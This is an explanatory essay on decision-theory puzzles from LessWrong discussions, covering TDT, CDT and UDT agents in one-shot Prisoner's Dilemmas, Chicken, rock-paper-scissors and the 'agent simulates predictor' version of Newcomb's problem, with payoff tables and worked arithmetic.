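Omega, LessWrong writers' name for a powerful being who sets such puzzles, has written two programs that run TDT and cannot modify themselves. One is designed to maximize paperclips and the other staples, so neither's goal depends on how well the other does. You write a third program, knowing how Omega's two work, and they read its source code. Omega then picks two of the three at random to play a Prisoner's Dilemma once, without telling either which opponent it has.

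| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **You defect** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If you submit a CDT program, it will defect, by the dominance argument, and Omega's programs can tell this from its code. When Omega picks one of the TDT programs to play, its opponent is equally likely to be the other TDT program or yours. The two TDT programs reason identically about the same situation, so each treats its own choice as determining the other's. If a TDT program cooperates, it gets 5 against the other TDT program and 0 against yours, or 2.5 on average. If it defects, either opponent defects too, and it gets 1. So the TDT programs cooperate, and your program, which only plays against them, gets 6 whenever it plays.

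If you submit a TDT program, all three programs reason alike and cooperate, and yours gets 5. The CDT program is therefore the better choice, whichever theory you follow. Omega's programs read the code you submit, so your choice causally affects what they do, and CDT and TDT agree about such effects.

The TDT programs would still cooperate if the chance of being matched with each other were far lower than one in two. Let *p* be the chance that a TDT program's opponent mirrors its choice. Against such an opponent, cooperating earns 5 and defecting earns 1, a difference of 4. If the opponent's move doesn't depend on the program's own, defecting earns exactly 1 more, since it yields 6 instead of 5 or 1 instead of 0. Cooperating is therefore better when 4*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/5. Two TDT programs would still cooperate in a pool with three CDT programs, where one in four possible opponents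 mirrors them. With four CDT programs, either choice would be equally good, and with five, the TDT programs would defect.

The result does not depend on the exact payoffs. Suppose they are 3, 1, 5 and 0, and a TDT program faces a mirror with probability *p* and a certain defector otherwise. It gets 3*p* on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperating is better when *p* is above one third. In the three-player game *p* is well above that, and your CDT program would earn 5 where a TDT program would earn 3.

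### "Stupid winners" and the wish to be replaced

Wei Dai asked why TDT leads to "stupid winners", meaning players who come out ahead by reasoning in a way that TDT's supporters consider inferior. The question was awkward because Yudkowsky had argued for TDT by saying that it wins. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* criticizes philosophers for consulting their intuitions about what is reasonable before looking at "which agents walk away with huge heaps of money". In the three-player game, the CDT program comes out ahead. Wei Dai also wondered whether this complaint was any better than that of a two-boxer who asks why the stupid people keep getting rich.

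The game also seemed to show that an agent running TDT would want to replace it. Suppose you run TDT, can rewrite your own code, and have to play in person. Omega's programs will read whatever code you have when the game begins. They can't rewrite themselves, so if you turn yourself into a defector, they will still cooperate and you will get 6 instead of 5. If the stakes are high enough, you should abandon TDT before the game starts.

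Yudkowsky objected that a TDT agent with a good reason to become a CDT agent would have an equally good reason to defect without rewriting itself. Wei Dai answered that rewriting its code also makes the agent indistinguishable from a player who followed CDT all along, so Omega's programs cannot treat it differently. Another participant doubted this would work, because the programs could infer that a player with CDT code had probably adopted it for this purpose. How well it works must depend on how common genuine CDT players are.

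### Whether the game falls outside TDT's range

Yudkowsky's claim of reflective consistency covered only problems in which the payoff depends on the type of decision an agent makes, and not otherwise on the algorithm behind it. He replied that Wei Dai's game is not one of these. The payoffs for your program show why:

| Your program's move | If it runs CDT | If it runs TDT |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 5 | 5 |
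| **Defect** | 6 | 1 |

A CDT program can defect while Omega's programs cooperate, but if a TDT program defected, the same reasoning would lead Omega's programs to defect as well.

This reply preserves the claim as Yudkowsky worded it, but it has a drawback. Omega doesn't reward or punish anyone for running a particular algorithm. The columns differ only because two of the players run TDT and the third may or may not. TDT's main attraction is that it lets similar reasoners cooperate, so it should also cover groups in which only some players run TDT. Under this reply, its guarantee doesn't extend to those groups.

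### Whether the TDT programs could deter you

Yudkowsky also suggested that the TDT programs might defect whenever they see a CDT submission. Your CDT program would then earn 1, while a TDT program would earn 5. You chose CDT only because you expected the others to tolerate it, so they can change your choice by refusing to.

Carrying out the threat hurts the TDT programs, which get 1 each by defecting when they could have averaged 2.5. Suppose a fraction *q* of submitters would switch to TDT under the threat, while the rest would submit CDT regardless. The threat then earns the TDT programs 5*q* + (1 − *q*) on average, compared with 2.5 if they tolerate CDT and every submitter chooses it. The threat is therefore worth making only if *q* is greater than 3/8.

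Wei Dai accepted that with deterrence the game has at least two equilibria, one in which you submit CDT and one in which you don't, and asked how to choose between them. He tried to block the threat by having Omega write its programs after seeing yours, building your code into their assumptions without mentioning you. Yudkowsky replied that the programs could still infer that somebody had chosen the code. Wei Dai then assumed it was common knowledge that Omega mostly picks players who followed CDT from the start. This makes *q* low in the sum above, so the threat to defect is no longer credible.

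The best answer to deterrence is to replace the submitter with a random mutation, which has no plans that a threat could change. cousin_it put this game first on a list of open problems, and in the discussion below *Another attempt to explain UDT* (cousin_it, 2010), one participant asked why anyone still thought it unresolved. Wei Dai replied thirteen years later with an evolutionary version. In a population of TDT agents, a mutation turns one into a CDT agent. Everybody knows that this has happened but not to whom. When agents pair off at random, the TDT agents still cooperate because their partners are probably TDT agents too, while the mutant defects and does better.

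If agents also reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, the mutant's success eventually leaves everyone worse off. When TDT agents make up a share *p* of a large population, each averages 5*p*. A CDT agent averages 6*p* + (1 − *p*) = 5*p* + 1, which is 1 more. CDT agents therefore spread until the TDT share falls to one fifth. Then the remaining TDT agents start defecting too, and everybody gets 1, down from 5 at the start. The TDT agents could stop the spread by defecting earlier, but only if they care about later generations, and in a one-shot game they have no reason to.

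### The card marked "defect"

In his most quoted reply, Yudkowsky compares the CDT program to a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it. If the chance of meeting the card is low enough, a population of TDT agents may keep cooperating. The card will then get 6, but nobody would conclude that it is more rational than the agents.

This is right as a point about rationality, since the card would also defect in games where defecting is disastrous. But it resembles the two-boxer's defence that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people, which TDT's supporters don't accept. Yudkowsky said he wanted to be careful with the argument because a card marked "take only the opaque box" does beat CDT agents in Newcomb's problem, and he counts that against CDT.

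Yudkowsky separates the two cases by asking who wrote the card. A card that nobody chose is independent of what the TDT programs do, but it can't adapt to any other problem. If you write "defect" on a card because you have worked out that the TDT programs will cooperate anyway, your choice depends on their reasoning and they may be able to respond to it, so you can't claim that the card's move was fixed before theirs. Yudkowsky thought that Wei Dai had assumed this priority without justifying it, though he admitted that TDT had no finished account of which choices come first in this sense.

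The question about authorship is a reasonable challenge to someone who designs a program for this game, but not to the mutant, which is about as close to an authorless card as a reasoning agent can be. Unlike a card, the mutant can also make plans, assess evidence and do well in most ordinary situations, so calling it inflexible doesn't explain away its success.

### Ninety-nine against one

Seven years later, Yudkowsky (2016) returned to the problem with more players in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*. LDT stands for logical decision theory, which covers TDT, UDT and their relatives. Ninety-nine LDT agents and one CDT agent play one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas and can't read one another's code. Suppose each agent plays every other once with Wei Dai's payoffs. If the LDT agents cooperate and the CDT agent defects, each LDT agent gets 98 × 5 = 490 and the CDT agent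 gets 99 × 6 = 594. If the LDT agents all defected too, every agent would get 99.

In his main counterargument, Yudkowsky introduces an agent running "LDT-Prime", a slight variant of LDT that doesn't regard itself as moving in step with the others. It defects in the tournament and earns as much as the CDT agent would, but still takes one box in Newcomb's problem. So the CDT agent's success doesn't depend on anything specific to CDT. This seems correct, but it doesn't help the other ninety-nine agents. If one of them decided to become LDT-Prime because of this argument, the rest would make the same decision, and they would all defect against one another.

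Yudkowsky also argued that the tournament is unfair, comparing it to a case in which a $20 bill lies in the street. Two days ago, Omega bombed an orphanage if and only if the LDT algorithm's output on seeing the bill is to pick it up. An LDT agent leaves the money, while a CDT agent takes it because doing so can't change the past. The CDT agent thinks the test was fair, since anyone could have taken the bill, and that the LDT agent failed it. To the LDT agent, the same act has terrible consequences for one algorithm and none for the other. He considers the tournament unfair in the same way, because the LDT agent faces 98 players who will mirror it and the CDT agent faces none.

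The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Omega singles out one algorithm for punishment in the orphanage story, whereas the tournament treats all programs alike and the asymmetry comes from which other programs entered. Yudkowsky grants much of this, conceding that the tournament seems in some sense natural or realistic. He also concedes that even the orphanage story technically refutes the common claim that LDT does best on every fair problem where CDT does best, and on others too.

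Jaime Sevilla Molina, commenting on the article, could not see how LDT was losing. With payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for defecting against a cooperator, who gets 0, Sevilla calculated that an LDT agent would total 198 if it cooperates and 100 if it defects, and that a CDT agent in its place would get 100. (The exact totals are 196 and 99, because one of the 99 opponents is a defector.) But the CDT agent's total is that low only if all the other LDT agents switch to CDT too. If just one switched, it would get 3 from each of the 98 remaining LDT agents and 1 from the other CDT agent, for a total of 295. The group does better if all its members use LDT than if they all use CDT, but a single member does better by using CDT while the others keep LDT. The disagreement is largely about which of these comparisons matters.

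### Uncorrelated and unidentified

The CDT program wins because its choice is independent of its opponents' choices and because they can't tell when they are facing it. Each condition is necessary. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, considers an agent following functional decision theory, TDT's successor, that knows its opponent follows CDT. It has nothing to gain by cooperating, so it defects. If Omega announced the pairings in the three-player game, the TDT programs would cooperate with each other and defect against yours, and your best submission would change:

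| You submit | Opponents unidentified | Opponents identified |
|---|---|---|
| **CDT program** | 6 | 1 |
| **TDT program** | 5 | 5 |

The CDT agent benefits from concealment, but it does not deceive the other players. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Wei Dai, 2023) lists the game as an open problem. One reader replied that the CDT agent gains only by tricking the others about its code, and that this is not a problem for TDT. Wei Dai answered that nobody is being tricked. The TDT agents know that a CDT agent is among the players and assign the right probability to meeting it. They still cooperate because they lose less to one defector than they would by defecting against each other.

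Another reader argued that the game favours small groups over large ones, whatever decision theory they use. Suppose there are two groups, and each member's choice mirrors those of its own group but not those of the other. By the one-fifth rule, a group that makes up less than a fifth of the population should defect and a larger one should cooperate, so the small group earns more even if both run TDT. Yudkowsky had made a similar suggestion in 2009, adding that an agent can't leave a large group on purpose, since the other members would reason the same way and leave too.

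Wei Dai objected that the situation is not symmetrical, because a lone TDT agent among CDT agents gains nothing. The CDT agents defect whatever happens, so it can only defect too. This is true, and it means that a minority needs a cooperative majority to exploit, but it doesn't give CDT any special merit. When the two groups are equal in size and both run TDT, everyone cooperates and gets 5. If one group runs CDT instead, its members get only 3.5, though the TDT agents get even less, 2.5.

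Computing power itself plays no part in this result. The CDT program would earn 6 whether it ran on a bigger or a smaller machine than Omega's programs. Omega's programs read and understand all of its code, but this doesn't help them because they don't know which program they are playing against. Computing power would matter only if one player's ability to work out the other's move changed what it is reasonable for them to do. Later in the same exchange, Wei Dai proposed that it does, because it determines which player in effect moves first.

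## A one-shot game in which the second player can compute the first player's move

In the same August 2009 discussion as the three-player game, Wei Dai described a two-player game in which computing power does change the outcome. Two agents play a single Prisoner's Dilemma in turn, and the second player sees the first player's move before moving. Both reason roughly as TDT agents do, but they are not copies of each other. Wei Dai supposed that the second player has enough computing power to simulate the first and work out its move. In that case, each player earns 1 instead of the 3 that each could have earned.

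This game is the closest of the 2009 cases to "agent simulates predictor". A reader credited Drescher with showing that powerful agents can do worse than limited ones. Drescher replied, in *All of Gary_Drescher's Comments + Replies*, that Wei Dai and others had already discussed Prisoner's Dilemmas with a similar problem.

### How 3 each becomes 1 each

Suppose first that the second player follows CDT. It defects whichever move it sees, by the dominance argument. The first player can foresee this, so it defects too, and each gets 1. Seeing the other's move is enough for players like this to lose cooperation, even without a powerful computer.

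A second player following UDT can do better. It compares how the whole game would go if its program responded to cooperation by cooperating or by defecting. Because the players reason alike, a second player that returns cooperation is more likely to meet a first player that cooperates.

Let *a* be the chance that the first player cooperates if the second player's program returns cooperation, and *b* the chance that the first player cooperates if the program exploits cooperation. If the first player defects, the second also defects and gets 1. On average, the second player gets 3*a* + (1 − *a*) = 1 + 2*a* by returning cooperation and 5*b* + (1 − *b*) = 1 + 4*b* by exploiting it. Returning cooperation is better when *a* is more than twice *b*. For example, if *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.2, the second player averages 2.8 by returning cooperation and 1.8 by exploiting it.

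The first player gets 1 by defecting. By cooperating, it gets 3 if the second player also cooperates and 0 otherwise, so it cooperates if it thinks the second player has more than a one in three chance of doing the same. If the two players reason similarly enough, they both cooperate and get 3 each.

Now suppose the second player runs the first player's program to the end and the output is "cooperate". The second player is then certain that the first player will cooperate, whatever the second player does, so *a* and *b* are both 1.

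| Second player's reply to cooperation | Expected payoff before the simulation | Payoff after the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2.8 | 3 |
| **Defect** | 1.8 | 5 |

The second player does better by defecting whether the simulation outputs "cooperate" or "defect", so it defects in both cases. A first player that expects this also defects. The simulation therefore outputs "defect", and each player gets 1.

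Wei Dai's explanation was that there is no correlation without uncertainty. A correlation describes how two uncertain things vary together, and a move a player already knows doesn't vary.

The order of the moves in time makes no difference to this argument. If the players chose simultaneously in separate rooms, the second could still compute the first's move before choosing. But it matters that the players are similar and not identical. An agent that tried to simulate an exact copy of itself in the same situation would be computing its own decision, so it could not know the result before deciding. A stronger player can finish simulating a program that merely resembles its own before choosing its move.

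### Why UDT ignores an observation but not a calculation

An agent that follows UDT doesn't update on what it observes, which is supposed to protect it from losses of this kind. Wei Dai set out the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a few days before he described the game. The agent's program receives one input, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns one output. A conventional Bayesian agent would use the input to rule out every possibility that conflicts with it and rescale the probabilities of the rest. A UDT agent skips this step and compares the outputs it could return.

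The second player's input includes the first player's move. So even after seeing the first player cooperate, the agent works out what its program should return when the input is "the first player cooperated", and it counts the effect of that answer on whether the first player cooperates at all.

To answer, however, the agent has to know how the first player's move depends on its own output. That is a mathematical question about what a certain program returns, and no real agent can settle every such question. Wei Dai proposed handling this with a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which estimates, for each output the agent might choose, how likely the world-program is to run in one way or another. *Towards a New Decision Theory* leaves open how this subroutine works and, more generally, how to reason about mathematical uncertainty.

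One of its examples, the coin toss described earlier, shows how much the agent's choice depends on the subroutine. The predictor asks for $100 on heads, and on tails it pays $10,000 if it expects the agent to pay on heads. The agent pays only if the subroutine reports that paying raises the probability that the predictor foresees payment by more than one percentage point. Above that threshold, the expected gain (half of $10,000 times the increase) exceeds the expected cost (half of $100).

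Seeing the coin land heads doesn't reduce that increase, because the agent doesn't update on the coin. But if the subroutine could run the predictor's program to the end, it would return the same prediction whether or not the agent paid, so the increase would be zero and the agent would refuse to pay. This doesn't happen in the usual version of the puzzle because the predictor is more powerful than the agent. In Wei Dai's game, the agent is more powerful than the player whose move it needs to influence.

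UDT can't simply refuse to update on calculations as it does on coin flips. When an agent ignores a coin flip, it still gives weight to a world in which the coin landed the other way, and such a world is at least possible. Once the agent has worked out that a program returns "cooperate", a world in which the same program returns "defect" is a contradiction, and an accurate subroutine gives it no probability. More generally, the problem with logical uncertainty is that "if you analyze it enough, it goes away", according to a remark preserved among Drescher's comments.

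Wei Dai did not think that UDT had to fail in this game. If the subroutine maximizes accuracy, it will simulate the opponent whenever it can, which leads to mutual defection. A less accurate subroutine might lead to a better outcome, but UDT chooses only the agent's output, not how the subroutine works. Wei Dai counted the game as one more unsolved problem.

The problem was also hard to resolve because there was no agreed way to measure logical correlation. Wei Dai complained that other participants spoke confidently about such correlations when they could not even say how to assign a probability to an unproved statement like P = NP. Yudkowsky agreed that a formal theory was missing, but answered that people reason about unfinished mathematics all the time, apparently with good results. The values of *a* and *b* in the sums above are assumptions, because the theory provides no method for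 calculating them.

### A second player that copies

Knowing the first player's move does no harm if the second player is committed to the right rule for responding to it. A rule specifies whether to cooperate or defect in response to each of the first player's two possible moves, so there are four possible rules. The table shows the outcome under each rule if the first player knows the rule and chooses its own best move.

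| Second player's rule | First player gets by cooperating | First player gets by defecting | Resulting payoffs (first, second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3 | 5 | 5, 0 |
| **Always defect** | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Copy the first player's move** | 3 | 1 | 3, 3 |
| **Do the opposite** | 0 | 5 | 5, 0 |

Copying gives the second player 3, and none of the other rules gives it more than 1. A second player that copies knows the first player's move just as surely as one that always defects, so the loss can't come from the knowledge alone. It comes from using the knowledge to judge "cooperate" and "defect" as single acts, after the first player's move has become a fixed fact. At that point, copying means accepting 3 when 5 is available. (Choosing a whole policy in advance is also a proposed remedy for other problems of this type.)

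If the players move simultaneously, the second player needs the extra computing power to copy the first player's move, because it can't see that move and has to compute it. When the players reason so differently that both would otherwise defect, a second player that can simulate the first and is known to copy its move raises both payoffs from 1 to 3. The ability to simulate the first player can therefore make cooperation possible between dissimilar players, even though it can destroy cooperation between similar ones.

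A version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes has almost the same structure. According to Drescher, the predictor simulates what the chooser would do on seeing $1,000,000 in the large box, and puts the money there only if the simulated chooser takes that box alone. Drescher recommends that a real chooser who sees the money still leave the other $1,000, arguing that the large box would probably have been empty if the chooser were going to take both. Similarly, a second player that has seen or computed the first player's cooperation can reason that the first player would probably have defected if the second player were the kind that exploits cooperation.

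Wei Dai's principle that no uncertainty implies no correlation seems right about probabilities, but it is less clear whether it settles what the second player should do. A borrower with the money already in the bank is certain that the lender has paid, but the lender may have paid only because the borrower seemed likely to repay. The payment can depend on the borrower's character even when the borrower is certain that it was made. UDT needed a way to represent such dependence once the uncertainty was gone, but its subroutine used only probabilities.

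### How the weaker player can foresee the defection

A later participant in the discussion was puzzled about how the first player can know that the second will defect, since the second player has more computing power and the first can't simulate it. The participant wondered whether the first player could reason that a stronger opponent would simulate it, conclude that their choices were uncorrelated, and defect no matter what. The participant found it very odd that the outcome should depend on computing power in this way.

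Reasoning of that kind is enough if the first player knows the last step of the second player's program. Suppose the program simulates the first player to find its move, then outputs whichever reply earns more against that move. The first player may be unable to run this simulation, but it can still prove that the program will output "defect", since defecting earns more against either move. The proof is short no matter how long the simulation takes.

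The same method shows when the first player should cooperate. If the program's last step is to output the recorded move, the first player can prove that it will get 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

Both proofs require the first player to know how the second player uses its large computer, not just that it has one. Without that knowledge, the first player has to estimate the chance that the second player would return cooperation. With the usual payoffs, it defects only if it thinks the second player is at least twice as likely to exploit its cooperation as to return it.

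### Whether the second player has to run the simulation

Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong contributor whose ideas helped shape UDT, doubted that the second player would learn anything as simple as "cooperate" or "defect". The first player's move could depend on the second player's, so analyzing the first player might yield only a rule connecting the two moves. Wei Dai replied that the second player can keep simulating until the first player runs out of time and has to output something.

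Wei Dai was right that the simulation ends with a definite move. But Nesov's point still holds in another form, because that move depends on the second player's program. For example, suppose the first player cooperates if it can prove that the second will return cooperation, and otherwise defects. Simulating it yields "cooperate" if the second player's last step is to copy the first player's move, and "defect" if the last step is to pick the better reply.

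Nesov also objected that exact simulation is a brute-force method and a bad idea here, since general statements about a program's behavior can be proved without running it to the end. He asked why the second player would choose a method that provokes mutual defection.

Wei Dai answered that in UDT as he had formulated it, the second player has no choice about whether to simulate the first player exactly, because a subroutine that the theory treats as a black box decides this. If the subroutine does run the simulation, both players defect. He asked what should replace the black box. He added that banning simulation would not work, because simulating the opponent is sometimes clearly right, as in rock-paper-scissors.

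In a brief reply, Nesov treated an agent's uncertainty about mathematics as part of its preferences, like its starting probabilities and values, except that these preferences are about mathematical structures. That might allow an agent to keep giving weight to a possibility that a calculation has ruled out, much as a UDT agent gives weight to the outcome of a coin flip that didn't occur. Wei Dai said he didn't understand how such preferences could be represented in general, and asked Nesov to explain.

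Nesov's objection shows that mutual defection is avoidable, and I find no good defence of the original subroutine against it. But the objection doesn't provide an algorithm that recognises when to stop calculating. The second player would need a way to discover that a simulation will hurt it before running one, and the same method would have to lead it to run the simulation in rock-paper-scissors.

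### The logical order of decisions

Wei Dai proposed a more general way to think about such games, suggesting that who acts first depends on who can simulate whom. In ordinary games with moves in turn, players can reason backwards from the last move, as with the CDT players above. This doesn't work for agents that predict each other, because an early move may depend on a prediction of a later one. Yudkowsky had already listed the question of who acts first in such cases as an open problem.

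Suppose Alice can simulate Bob, but Bob cannot simulate Alice. In Wei Dai's definition, simulating Bob requires trustworthy information about his source code, and either enough computing power to run it in full or enough intelligence to analyse it by reliable shortcuts. Bob then moves first in the logical order of decisions, regardless of who acts first in time. He can treat Alice's choice as a response to his own, while she has to take his choice as given.

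Computing power is only one of three things that matter under this definition. A huge computer doesn't help Alice if she lacks Bob's code, and a clever shortcut can replace a huge computer. The definition also leaves undefined who goes first when neither player can simulate the other, or when both can partly do so.

Yudkowsky thought that moving second in this sense was always a disadvantage, though he asked for counterexamples. Since both players would want to move first, he expected neither to manage it, and he expected the right theory not to contain one fixed order of decisions. Someone replied that the players might randomise instead, as players do in some games with simultaneous moves, but had not developed the idea.

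### Chicken and rock-paper-scissors

Yudkowsky's example was Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose each gets 2 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. Once one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other can either swerve and get 1 or crash and get 0.

A weak driver can get the same result without touching the wheel, by deciding to go straight and relying on the stronger driver to compute this and swerve. The stronger driver can't count on being simulated, though a weaker driver may still be able to prove what the stronger one will do.

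Other participants soon gave counterexamples. One said that moving second seemed bad only because people kept choosing examples in which it was. In war, a commander who knows the enemy's plan and keeps their own secret has the advantage. Reaching an objective first can also be a great advantage, which shows that order in time differs from logical order. A buyer and a seller unsure of the fair price may each want the other to name a figure first. Wei Dai added rock-paper-scissors, where a player whose move the opponent can compute always loses.

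The table below compares the three games, assuming the stronger player always picks the best reply to the move it computes. The middle column gives the payoffs for two equally strong players who reason alike and know it. A win at rock-paper-scissors counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

| Game | Equal players | Weaker player, whose move is computed | Stronger player, who computes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chicken** | 2, 2 | 3 | 1 |
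| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 3, 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Rock-paper-scissors** | 0, 0 | −1 | 1 |

The stronger player ends up worse off in Chicken and better off in rock-paper-scissors, and in both games the weaker player's payoff changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Of the three games, only the Prisoner's Dilemma leaves both players worse off. The weaker player gains nothing by moving first in that game, because the stronger player's best reply is to defect whatever the weaker player does.

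Yudkowsky objected that the table's way of playing rock-paper-scissors misidentifies who moves first. In his view, a player moves logically first by choosing a conditional strategy, such as "rock if you play scissors, paper if you play rock", and then simulating the opponent to find out which part applies. Wei Dai asked what this player would do if the opponent chose a move by dividing the first googolplex digits of pi by 3 and using the remainder, and only the opponent could do the calculation. A conditional strategy works only for a player who can find out whether its conditions hold, so the ability to simulate the opponent still matters.

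Wei Dai and Yudkowsky disagree partly because they define "first mover" differently. For Wei Dai, it is the player whose choice the other can compute, while for Yudkowsky it is the player who fixes a rule to which the other has to adapt. These can be different players, as when the second player copies the first player's move. The first player is then the first mover by Wei Dai's definition, but the second player is by Yudkowsky's, because it fixes a rule and the first player adapts by cooperating. In Chicken, a strong driver whose program goes straight whatever it computes would get 3 against any weak driver able to read and understand that program. But the weak driver may have fixed a similar rule, and neither definition determines whose rule came first.

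In rock-paper-scissors, neither player has to be predictable to the other if they have equal computing power. The participants considered a tournament in which each program can read the other's code, has no source of random numbers, and gets exactly 100 million steps. A program that stops without choosing a move loses 2 points. A good strategy is to start from a randomly chosen number, repeatedly apply the cryptographic function SHA-512 until the steps have almost run out, and use the result to choose a move. No shortcut is known for repeating this function so few times, so an opponent would need about the same number of steps to compute the result and would have no time left to use it. An opponent with somewhat more steps could win every time. A private source of random numbers would protect even a much weaker player.

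### Whether the extra power can go unused

According to Yudkowsky, a central intuition behind TDT is that more computing power, knowledge or self-control should never harm a rational agent. The agent can always leave the extra unused, as a decision-maker with no opponent can. He took an agent's regret at having more computing power or knowledge as a sure sign that it would want to rewrite its own decision rule.

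Wei Dai replied that an agent following TDT can't always choose to use less computing power, for two reasons. One is that its choice may be correlated with its opponent's. Suppose two equally strong TDT drivers are about to play Chicken, and one decides not to compute the other's move so that it can safely go straight. The other reasons the same way and does the same, so they crash and get 0 each. A driver who simply lacks the power, and whose opponent knows it, doesn't have this problem, because its weakness didn't come from a decision that the opponent would also make.

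The other reason is that the opponent may not believe the stronger player has held back, since a weaker player can't simulate a stronger one to check. The Prisoner's Dilemma requires only modest trust. The first player will still cooperate if it thinks the second has more than a one-in-three chance of holding back and returning cooperation. A program that openly limits itself, for instance by stopping after a fixed number of steps, could earn that trust from anyone who can read its opening lines. An agent that hides its code would have to rely on its reputation.

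Yudkowsky thought computing power was irrelevant. He argued that TDT's central reasoning takes very little computation in simple problems, and that the contest over who moves first is about the logical structure of the situation. He found it odd that agents would compete to be stupider. He said the loop "I simulate you simulating me" ends quickly in the simple cases he could analyse, and that an agent too weak to work through it would be too weak to use TDT at all. This answers Wei Dai only if such an agent does worse. In Chicken, an opponent who drives straight because it can't work out anything better gets 3 against every driver who would rather swerve and get 1 than crash and get 0.

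Yudkowsky had also said that evolved creatures might manage to move first by reasoning crazily. Wei Dai suggested that lacking computing power could count as a kind of craziness. Yudkowsky said he meant something much crazier, such as seeing that a conclusion doesn't follow and believing it anyway.

His better argument was that the stronger player doesn't have to give in to whatever move it computes. An agent should respond to offers that it wants others to make, and ignore most threats, because giving in encourages more of them. It should decide beforehand to accept a mutually profitable trade of silver for gold, but to refuse a ransom demand from someone who has arranged to destroy the universe unless it pays, even though both of them will die. So a strong driver should not reward an opponent for throwing away the steering wheel, and a strong second player in the Prisoner's Dilemma should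 cooperate when it finds that the first player cooperates.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma this recommends the same behaviour as copying, and the second player loses nothing by it if the first can foresee it. In Chicken it is risky. With the payoffs above, refusing to swerve earns 2 against each opponent it deters and 0 against each it doesn't, while giving in always earns 1, so refusing does better only if it deters more than half of the opponents. It can't deter an opponent too weak to foresee it.

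## Newcomb's problem when the chooser can simulate the predictor

In April 2010, Drescher proposed "agent simulates predictor" (ASP), a version of Newcomb's problem in which the chooser has a bigger computer than the predictor. Vladimir Slepnev, who writes on LessWrong as cousin_it, posted it there in 2011 with Drescher's permission, as an example of what a small decision theory mailing list was working on.

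The boxes and the sums of money are the usual ones. The predictor knows which decision theory the chooser follows and how much computing power the chooser has, and works out from these general facts what the chooser will do, without running the chooser's program. The chooser follows UDT and has enough computing power to run the predictor's whole program before choosing.

### How the stronger chooser ends up with $1,000

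A UDT chooser too weak to compute the prediction has to estimate how the prediction depends on its own output. Let *p* be the chance that the opaque box is full if the chooser's program outputs "one box", and *q* the chance that it is full if the output is "two boxes". One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 on average, and two-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. One-boxing is better whenever *p* exceeds *q* by more than 0.001. If the chooser thinks the predictor is right 99% of the time, *p* is 0.99 and *q* is 0.01, so the chooser takes one box.

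A chooser with the bigger computer runs the predictor's program and learns the prediction. If the prediction is "one box", the opaque box is certainly full, even supposing the chooser takes both, so *p* and *q* are both 1. If the prediction is "two boxes", they are both 0. Either way, *p* and *q* are equal, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, and the chooser takes both. This happens even under UDT, which doesn't update on observations, because the chooser learns the prediction by calculating it.

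The predictor can follow this argument without repeating any of the chooser's calculations, since the chooser takes both boxes whatever the simulation shows. The predictor therefore leaves the opaque box empty. The chooser's simulation correctly returns "two boxes", and the chooser takes both and gets $1,000.

The prediction and the simulation are both accurate, and nobody could have got more than $1,000 from those two boxes. Yet a weaker chooser would have received $1,000,000 if the predictor could tell that it would take one box. So would a chooser with the same large computer and a different decision theory, if the predictor could deduce that this theory leads to one-boxing. The original chooser does worse because it has a large computer and also follows a rule of acting on whatever result the computer produces.

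A chooser following CDT would also get $1,000, but it gets that in the ordinary problem too, however much computing power it has. ASP is more awkward for UDT, which was meant to improve on CDT. UDT takes one box in the ordinary problem, but the extra computing power makes it take both, as CDT does.

One reader asked whether the chooser could prove that relying on the simulation leads to only $1,000. The reply was that it could, but UDT as it then stood had no way to respond to such a proof. Running the simulation does no harm by itself. The chooser would still get the million if it ignored the result and took one box, provided the predictor could tell that it would. But UDT compares the two choices using everything it has worked out, and it has no rule for ignoring a result.

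### The Prisoner's Dilemma behind the problem

Of the Prisoner's Dilemmas that Drescher distilled into ASP, the closest is the game in which the second player can compute the first player's move. Its parts correspond to those of ASP one by one:

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Agent simulates predictor |
|---|---|---|
| **Stronger party** | Second player, who runs the first player's program | Chooser, who runs the predictor's program |
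| **Weaker party** | First player, who reasons about the second in general terms | Predictor, who reasons about the chooser in general terms |
| **Weaker party's moves** | Cooperate or defect | Fill the opaque box or leave it empty |
| **Stronger party's moves** | Cooperate or defect | Take one box or take both |
| **Stronger party's payoffs, best to worst** | 5, 3, 1, 0 | $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000, $0 |

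The payoffs in the last row come from matching outcomes. The second player gets 5 by defecting against a cooperator, just as the chooser gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes when the opaque one is full. Mutual cooperation corresponds to one-boxing with a full box, and mutual defection to two-boxing with an empty one. In both problems, the stronger party computes the other's move, treats it as settled, and picks the reply that gives it a higher payoff whichever move the other makes. The weaker party can foresee this reply from the last step of that reasoning. As a result, the stronger party gets its third-best outcome when it could have had its second-best.

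Slepnev used a Prisoner's Dilemma to explain why the central difficulty of decision theory doesn't get easier with more computing power. Two players know each other's source code, and one has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever stop. The obvious move for that player is to simulate the opponent, but it then finds that it would have been better off not looking at the result.

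As a distillation of the Prisoner's Dilemma, ASP leaves out the weaker party's interests. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first player defects to protect itself, because it would get 0 by cooperating with a defector. The predictor has no money at stake and leaves the box empty only because it correctly predicts that the chooser will take both boxes. So only the chooser loses in ASP, while both players lose in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The chooser gets less than a weaker chooser would have, but this is neither a joint loss nor a relative one, because the predictor has no payoff that could fall or be compared with the chooser's.

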